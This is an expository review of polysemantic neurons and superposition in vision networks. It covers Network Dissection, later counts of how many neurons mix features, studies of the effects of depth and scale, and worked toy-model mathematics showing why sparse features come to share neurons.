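A few striking examples of monosemantic or polysemantic neurons don't show that individual neurons are a sensible unit to study. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. If that were generally true, a neuron that detects dogs would be only one of many directions in activation space that do so.

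Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with a method that labels neurons automatically. They assembled a set of images, called Broden, in which people had marked the regions showing particular scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, for a total of 1,197 concepts. For each neuron they set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of its activations exceed, and marked the regions of every image where the neuron passed it. They then compared those regions with the regions for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

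IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

For example, if the neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "dog" cover 2,000 and the two overlap in 300, the score is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass it with an overlap of 77 pixels. However, they report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of the networks.

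Human raters checked the automatic labels for neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they saw 15 image patches that activated it and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. The first column below shows the number of neurons for which raters accepted a human-written description. The second shows the share of those neurons for which they also accepted the automatic label.

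| Convolutional layer | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

For the main test, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation vectors of the fifth layer's 256 neurons, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation reduced the number of different concepts with at least one detector by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. As with the 45-degree rotation of "curve" and "fur", no information is lost. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the test on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost a significant share of their detectors.

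Neurons in these networks line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, as one would expect in a layer with a privileged basis. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that many random directions also seemed interpretable, though at a lower rate than neurons.

The result does not show that most neurons are monosemantic, because Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each neuron. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could be counted as a cat detector. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, one neuron responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues call these "concept generalizations", which seems fair for horses and dogs. The method can also miss a neuron with one clear meaning if Broden has no label for it.

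Two further experiments suggest that the number of detectors depends on more than the task. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while leaving accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. In the other experiment, they tripled the width of the fifth layer to 768 neurons and replaced the layers after it. Many more detectors appeared, though width may not account for the whole gain. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts detected.

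### How many neurons are mixed?

In the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 percent coverage in early vision, the part of the network nearest the image.

The remaining 7,000 neurons are not necessarily all polysemantic, since some may have a single meaning that nobody had yet recognised. For instance, the team was at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other. These turned out to be a natural way of finding the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Conversely, people can understand a neuron reasonably well and still call it polysemantic, as with 4e:55. Olah's slides list the prevalence of polysemanticity as an open question.

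In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection so that a neuron's label could be a logical formula, such as "water OR river, AND NOT blue", instead of a single concept. They applied it to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on scenes. A neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the longer labels left much of the behaviour unexplained.

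Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, along with their formulas. They judged that 40 (31 percent) responded to at least some unrelated concepts and that the other 88 had learned a meaningful combination. Of those 88, 28 have formulas that look like nonsense. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images show that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the data had no label. Someone who read only the formulas might have called these 28 polysemantic too, for a total of 68 of 128 (53 percent).

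La Rosa and colleagues repeated the exercise on the same kind of network, but looked beyond the strongest activations. They divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and found a formula for each range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. They classed a neuron as highly specialised only if its formulas were related across all five ranges, and as polysemantic otherwise. Of 128 neurons, about 85 percent were polysemantic and about 15 percent were highly specialised.

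The 85 percent figure is more complete because it covers all activations, and La Rosa and colleagues found signs that the network uses several activation ranges to reach its decisions. But the labels are least meaningful for weak activations. In the weakest range, 93 percent of the neurons had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", the kind that the method also gives to untrained networks. A rule that requires five formulas to agree will also fail more neurons than a rule that examines one. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements are subjective and that the numbers are only indicative.

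There is also no fixed standard for judging whether the things a neuron responds to are related. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports, which could be two concepts or one, aviation. A count of mixed neurons therefore depends on the range of activations, the labels available and how broad a concept the judge will accept. For strong activations in this one layer, a reasonable estimate is that about a third of the neurons are mixed. Nobody has made a comparable count for an entire large convolutional network.

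### Does mixing increase with depth?

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to judge polysemanticity with a formula instead of a human judge. They compared neurons in the third and fourth of ResNet-50's four large convolutional blocks ("layer3" and "layer4").

Researchers collected the 50 image patches that activated each neuron most strongly. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Patches with similar content get similar lists. The index combines three scores.

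- **Separation (S).** An algorithm sorts the patches into between two and five clusters. Each patch then gets the value (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the patches in its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the value is 0.6. S is the average over all patches, for the number of clusters that makes it highest.
- **Match with categories (Q).** This measures how well the clusters agree with the category labels of the images the patches came from. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they correspond exactly.
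- **Nameability (D).** CLIP compares the average of each cluster with 1,602 short text descriptions. The score is the gap between the best match and the second best, averaged over the clusters.

All three scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar computed each one another 20 times on randomised data, a procedure called null calibration. They subtracted the average of the randomised scores from the real score, divided by the randomised scores' standard deviation and mapped the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68.

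The neurons in layer4 scored markedly higher. Their median was above the score of three-quarters of the neurons in layer3. One high-scoring neuron in layer4 had patches that split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring one responded consistently to dog faces. The index also distinguished real neurons from randomised data. If 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it achieved 0.987 for layer4 and 0.940 for layer3. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.599 for layer4, which conflicts with both its table and its introduction.)

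There are good reasons to doubt that the index measures mixing, however. The randomised data for S are the same patches, randomly rotated. Rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so it shouldn't change S, and every neuron should score close to 0.5. Yet the paper reports that S alone perfectly separates real neurons from randomised ones in layer4, so either the description or the calculation must be wrong. D is higher when clusters have clear names, even if two clusters have the same name.

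The design of the comparison between layers may also favour layer4. Layer4 neurons tend to respond to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels, which fit category labels well. Layer3 neurons respond more to textures and simple patterns that occur across many categories. A layer3 neuron that responded to both stripes and latticework would probably score low on Q even if the two patterns were unrelated.

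The ranking of individual neurons is unstable too. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and changing CLIP's text encoder gave D scores that correlated at about 0.21. Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, and a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this to confirm that the clusters are real, but a neuron that responds to both clusters should have responded well to both patches. *DUNE* (2026) uses simpler measures adapted from Dreyer and colleagues, such as the distance between two clusters of a neuron's top 30 images. These measures need no category labels but still rely on CLIP to measure similarity.

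Other evidence on depth is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues saw amalgams in the late hidden layers and none in the early ones, and the 80 percent coverage that Olah reported for early vision is far above the 30 percent for the whole network. But the raters in *Network Dissection* accepted descriptions for a larger share of neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer than in any earlier layer. These results disagree partly because people find a dog's face easier to describe than a texture, even if the texture neuron responds to nothing else. Also, mixtures that strike people as absurd, like cats and cars, cannot occur until a network has neurons that respond to cats and cars. There is good evidence that such mixtures appear in later layers, but much weaker evidence that the share of mixed neurons rises steadily with depth.

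### Do larger networks have clearer neurons?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer neurons. They might, because a larger network has more neurons to distribute among its features. The nine image classifiers tested ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

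More than 1,900 people took part online and gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that excited it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs excited it more. Guessing would give 50 percent correct. The researchers picked a layer at random and then a random neuron within it, so that the larger late layers would not dominate.

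Participants were right about 80 percent of the time, and the figure varied little between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. More accurate classifiers did not have clearer neurons. Depth made no substantial difference in most networks, but in the two trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearer than earlier ones. Participants did worse on every network when the examples were optimised images instead of photographs.

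The 80 percent figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. Performance fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were optimised images. People who had seen the images that most activated a neuron thus had little idea how it would respond to more ordinary ones. This is another reason to be cautious about any count based on top images alone.

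The study measures how well people can predict which images activate a neuron, which is related to polysemanticity but not the same. A polysemantic neuron can get a high score, since a participant who saw cats and cars among the examples for 4e:55 could easily choose a cat over a teapot. It is also possible for a neuron that responds to one subtle texture to get a low score. The study does show that, at least in these nine networks, scale alone did not make neurons noticeably easier to understand.

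An average can hide opposite trends. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked separately at "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other, independently trained networks. Their vision models had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters and were transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between the patches instead of sliding filters over the image. To find these neurons, they ran the same 50,000 images through two networks and kept the pairs in which each neuron's activations correlated more with its partner's than with any other neuron's.

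The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a network that grows 15-fold, from 40,000 neurons to 600,000, has about four to seven times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by more than half. Dravid and colleagues also measured how clear each neuron was, using the language model GPT-5.4 to check whether the 20 images that most excited it reflected a single coherent feature. In larger networks, a larger share of Rosetta neurons passed this check, and a smaller share of the other neurons did.

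The average that Zimmermann and colleagues found could be flat because the minority of clear neurons got smaller but clearer, while the less clear majority got larger and even less clear. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies used different networks and judges, and Dravid and colleagues themselves treat the model's answers as a proxy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reported a human study of six vision transformers, with 13,400 responses from 377 people. People found the features of the four general-purpose models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, harder to interpret than those of ordinary classifiers of the same size. The study tested features extracted by sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, so it does not directly show how many neurons are mixed. But its result is consistent with the earlier study's finding that better performance does not bring clearer features.

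## Why would training pack several features into one neuron?

On the superposition account, mixed neurons let a layer represent more useful features than it has neurons, with only occasional interference because each feature is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, using artificial data whose features they had defined. In these networks, overlapping features lowered the loss once the features were rare enough, and gradient descent found the overlapping solutions.

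### A network that compresses its input

The artificial data rest on three assumptions about real features. Features are sparse, since most positions in a photograph contain no curve and no dog's head. Features outnumber neurons. They also differ in importance. A floppy-ear detector helps a classifier that has to tell many breeds of dog apart, but another feature might hardly help.

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The network first squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, which has only m numbers. It then tries to rebuild the original:

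x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

(Wᵢ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all inputs:

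L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Some interference is inevitable when the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, m, but it can be small. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound. If all directions have length 1, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is only 0.095. At this bound, one active feature would add less than a tenth of its strength to any other feature's output. Interference becomes a problem when many features are active together and their contributions add up.

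### Why a linear network never gains from overlap

Without the ReLU, the same network never benefits from storing extra features. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks, which assumes inputs that vary evenly around zero, to show that the loss then behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction. The first sum rewards the network for representing features, because it falls to zero as each length approaches 1. The second penalises overlap.

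Take two equally important features and one dimension, so that W is just a pair of numbers, (w₁, w₂). The loss is

(1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2w₁²w₂² = 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)²

The loss can't fall below 1, whatever the weights. Keeping one feature and dropping the other, W = (1, 0), gives a loss of 1, while storing both at full length, W = (1, −1), gives a loss of 2. In general, WᵀW can pass on at most m independent combinations of the features, and a linear network can't correct the resulting errors. Its best solution is therefore to keep the m most important features, roughly as principal component analysis does (a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most).

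### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU changes the result of the comparison. There are still two features and one dimension. Each feature has an importance of 1 and is active with probability p = 1 − S. There are two natural codes.

The network can keep the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always output the second feature's average. The only error is then the second feature's distance from its average. An active feature has an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3, so over all inputs these are p/2 and p/3. The expected squared error is the average square minus the square of the average:

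p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network can store both features as opposites, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs exactly because the ReLU removes the interference of −0.8 on the second output.

Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². With values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The smaller value exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its average square is the integral of 2t(1 − t)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Two such errors, with probability p², give an expected cost of

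p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active (p) | Cost of keeping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Suppose two features each appear independently with probability p. Dropping one of them adds to the loss every time that feature appears, so for rare features the added loss is roughly proportional to p. Having them share a neuron adds to the loss only when both appear, so the added loss is proportional to p². At p = 0.1, sharing adds about one-ninth as much loss as dropping a feature.

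These losses are for two fixed codes, but training can adjust both weights and biases. For example, making the opposite weights slightly larger than 1 lowers the loss from sharing a little further. The threshold also depends on importance. Each output contributes p²/6 to the loss from sharing, so if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 0.16, which means a less important feature has to be much rarer before sharing gives the lower loss.

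### Sudden changes and geometric patterns

Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The second feature was either left out, stored in the same dimension as the first, or given the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. They call such a sharp change a phase change, by analogy with ice turning into water. It happens because the losses of two codes cross, as they do at 4/7 above, so a tiny change in sparsity can switch the best code from one to the other.

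Some boundaries are gradual, however. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. The best weights change smoothly from keeping one feature to storing the two as opposites. McGrath also found that a different set of weights, W ≈ (0.71, 0.71), is best when both features are common and important. These weights make both outputs equal to the average of the two features, so the outputs no longer show which feature was present.

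Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Opposite directions come first because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so each active feature adds a positive false signal to its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove this signal too. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45. When a feature is at full strength, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour's is 0.45 − 0.45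 = 0. But at half strength, its own output is only 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the bias also weakens faint signals.

This works because sparse inputs usually have few active features. If each of five independent features is active 10 percent of the time, 59 percent of inputs have no active features, 33 percent have one, and 8 percent have two or more. As sparsity increases, inputs with a single active feature account for nearly all the loss, and the ReLU handles those well.

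### Networks whose neurons can be read directly

Features overlap in the networks described so far, but this doesn't show that individual neurons mix features. The middle layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so asking what one of its axes responds to would be meaningless.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer, h = ReLU(Wx), and kept the rest the same. Each row of W now contains one neuron's weights for all the features, and a neuron is polysemantic if its row has more than one substantial weight. They trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Training often got stuck in poor solutions, so at each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

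| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several features | Features stored on the mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As features become rarer, polysemantic neurons replace monosemantic ones, and over a wide range of rarity the same network contains both. The most important features are the last to lose their own neurons.

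In some rows of the table, the mixed neurons follow a simple code, although Elhage and colleagues found no very simple explanation for the row at 0.15. In the second row, two neurons represent three features: one feature activates both neurons, another activates only the first, and the last activates only the second. In the bottom row, each of the ten features corresponds to a different pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Adler and Shavit's hand-built construction also assigns each feature several neurons and lets these codes overlap, but here gradient descent found the pairs.

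Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this network: copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer, so training tends to bypass it. If the middle layer has biases, for instance, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. A fairer test needs a task that requires the ReLU.

### Computing with shared neurons

The absolute value is such a task. Two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, one for each sign:

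|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In this experiment, active features range from −1 to 1, and the network has separate input and output weights: h = ReLU(W₁x) and y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b). With three features and six neurons, training produced the solution a person would write down, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values. Bleher's hand-built quadrant classifier uses the same kind of neuron.

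Elhage and colleagues then had the network compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each feature was 80 percent as important as the one before, so the twenty-first mattered about 1 percent as much as the first. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Sharing therefore works for computation as well as storage.

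At intermediate sparsity, many neurons were monosemantic and a few were highly polysemantic. The monosemantic neurons tended to represent the most important features. Importance was a property of the features, so the set-up did not designate particular neurons to be monosemantic.

Many neurons also had one *primary* feature with a large weight and one or more *secondary* features with smaller weights. The primary feature causes almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, while its weaker activations have several causes. An observer who looked only at the images that activate the neuron most would call it monosemantic. This may partly explain why La Rosa and colleagues, who examined weak activations as well as strong ones, counted so many more polysemantic neurons than Mu and Andreas did. Elhage and colleagues point to a similar pattern in language models, where many neurons seem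 to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to others, though they regard the resemblance as only suggestive.

### Unequal sharing

In one of the absolute-value networks, most of the weights computed absolute values in the expected way, but two pairs of neurons handled multiple features using a trick that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition.

Consider a neuron that covers the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂. In ordinary sharing, its input weights are 1 and −1, and it feeds both outputs with a weight of 1. In the asymmetric version, its input weights are 2 and −½, and its output weights are ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. Each feature still reaches its own output at the correct strength, because 2 × ½ = 1 and ½ × 2 = 1. But the interference is no longer equal:

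| Type of sharing | Input | Neuron's activation | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (should be 0) |
| Ordinary | x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 1 | 1 (should be 0) | 1 |
| Asymmetric | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 (should be 0) |
| Asymmetric | x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 |

The second feature now causes only a small error in the output for the first, but the first causes a large error in the output for the second. Another neuron corrects this large error by becoming active when x₁ is positive and strongly inhibiting the output for the second feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of −5. In the third row, the output for the second feature becomes 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Only the small error of 0.25 remains, whereas ordinary sharing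 leaves two errors of 1.

The price is paid when both features are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron's activation is 2.5, and the second output is 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1. For sparse features this seldom happens. The example also shows why it can be misleading to study a mixed neuron alone. Its weights suggest a huge error that a second neuron prevents. (A few other weights in the network remained unexplained, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that they act as small biases.)

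### Which features end up together

So far we have treated the features as independent, but in photographs fur, ears and eyes tend to occur together, while some other features almost never occur together. To show what difference this makes in the two-feature example, the table gives the expected loss at p = 0.1 for three codes. "Merging" means W = (0.71, 0.71), which keeps only the features' average.

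| How the two features occur | Keep one | Store as opposites | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Always together, at independent strengths | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0083 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss. When features always occur together, the best option is to merge them into one, and the worst is to represent them as opposite directions in the same dimension.

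Elhage and colleagues found the same tendencies in larger examples. They trained networks with two dimensions and two pairs of features. When the members of a pair always occurred together, training placed them at right angles, where they could not interfere, and each shared its dimension with a member of the other pair. When the members of a pair never occurred together, training placed them in opposite directions. With three pairs of co-occurring features, there was no room to keep the members of each pair at right angles, so they ended up side by side on a hexagon. As the features became more common, the members of each pair merged.

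In a network trained with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, the features within each group were nearly at right angles to one another, and almost all the overlap was between groups. When an input contains only one group, such a network behaves almost as if it had no superposition.

Superposition may explain why mixed neurons often combine things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Features that share a neuron interfere with each other least when they rarely appear together, and a single patch of a photograph seldom shows both a cat's face and the front of a car. Two networks trained on the same images could also mix the same features, because the images have the same correlations, so finding a mixture in both networks would not show that it is a single feature.

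Features can also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from sharing that merely saves space. For example, a network might place the days of the week in a common plane because they form a cycle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The overlap would then carry information that would be lost if it were removed as noise.

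### Dividing up a limited capacity

Which features get a whole dimension, which share one and which get nothing? Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of a pair of opposites has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the dot products between different features are −½, which gives each a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. These examples reach that limit, since the capacities of the opposite pair add up to 1 in one dimension and those of the three directions add up to 2 in two dimensions.

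At the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. Otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. If more capacity would lower the loss by more than this amount even for a feature that already has a full dimension, that feature gets the dimension to itself. If even a feature's first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less, the feature gets none. This explains why so many features in the toy models have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

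Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity helped more than the last, it would always be better to complete one feature than to split the capacity between two. Scherlis and colleagues worked out when returns diminish in a network whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with too few neurons. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected loss is

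(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on the features themselves, and the second is the interference. κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's values divided by the square of their average square. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. When κ is large, the first sum dominates, so allowing some interference can lower the total.

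Features share dimensions in this network only if κ is above 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 1.8/p, so sharing is possible only when p is below 0.6. Features then share when their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. This range shrinks to nothing as p rises to 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18, the lower limit is 0.12λ, and a feature with an importance of 0.5λ gets 43 percent of a dimension.

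The threshold of 0.6 is close to the 4/7 of the earlier example, but the two come from different tasks and this is a coincidence. Better evidence comes from the more general agreement between two research groups that used different tasks and activation functions. Both found that important features get their own dimension, unimportant ones disappear, and those in between share dimensions if features are sparse.

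Features share dimensions differently in different models, and this affects how many features each neuron mixes. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups such as pairs and triangles, and each group has its own dimensions. If the neurons line up with these groups, each neuron mixes only a few features. In the sum-of-squares network, all the sharing features form one large group, so each neuron involved mixes many of them. Scherlis and colleagues infer that a network's design affects how badly its neurons are mixed. They also proved that the features of any layer that uses its full capacity must divide into groups at right angles to one another, with the directions in each group evenly balanced. Both patterns are consistent with this result. Ivanov and colleagues also derive the grouping for the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and classify the shapes that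 can occur within a group.

### How many features can a layer hold and still be read?

Capacity describes how the directions are arranged. It does not guarantee that a later layer can recover the features, which depends on how that layer reads them.

Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in one dimension with opposite signs, so h is the first feature minus the second. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder accounts for. The best linear decoder achieves an R² of ½, however rare the features are, because half the variation in h always comes from the other feature. The ReLU decoder achieves 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is on. This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

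A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, so it can act as a ReLU decoder. Testing for a feature with a purely linear method may therefore give a poor score even though the network can recover the feature almost perfectly.

A similar gap appears when many features are active. According to a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, reading back every possible combination of k active features with a single linear map takes a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of active features consistent with h, takes a number roughly proportional to k. Going from 10 active features to 100 takes about 100 times as many dimensions for the linear map but only about 10 times as many for the search, ignoring logarithms. An ordinary network layer can't run that search, so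 the second figure applies more to what a researcher's algorithm could recover than to what the next layer could.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study the toy model's decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are on or off. They require only that the output be positive for the active features and zero for the others. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair of feature directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7.

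When three features are active, they can raise an inactive feature's output to at most 3/7, and any two of them can lower the third's output to as low as 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. A bias of −4/7 separates these values, so the decoder is right for every set of three. With four active features, an inactive feature's output can rise to 4/7 and an active one's can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no bias works for every set.

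But such bad luck is rare, because positive and negative interference usually partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six active features that the decoder identifies correctly. They prove more generally that, for well-spread directions, the number of active features the decoder can handle in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, m. For typical random inputs, it can grow almost in proportion to m, up to order m/log n.

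These theorems help explain why superposition can work well on average but still fail on particular inputs, which may be linked to adversarial examples. They also support the toy model's solutions, because the arrangements proven to work resemble those that training finds, with small, balanced overlaps and a slightly negative bias. But the theorems concern directions that a mathematician chose or drew at random, and they deal with which features are active, not how strongly.

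Elhage and colleagues also use the theory of compressed sensing to derive a limit on how many features any method could pack in. The number of recoverable features is at most proportional to m/(p·log(1/p)), where m is the number of dimensions and p is the probability that a feature is active. Making features ten times rarer, from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01, raises this limit fivefold. For a given sparsity, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

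### What the toy models assume

The toy models show that superposition can arise from ordinary training and can produce both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Several researchers, including some at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, independently reproduced parts of the results. How well the explanation applies to image classifiers depends on the toy models' assumptions.

The most important limitation of the toy experiments is that the experimenters chose the features in advance. They supplied a list of separate features and asked the network to reproduce each one, or a simple function of it. Nobody has such a list for photographs. The toy data also contain more features than neurons by design, so the experiments can't show that the same is true of real images. And the main experiments assume that features are independent and equally sparse, which real features surely are not.

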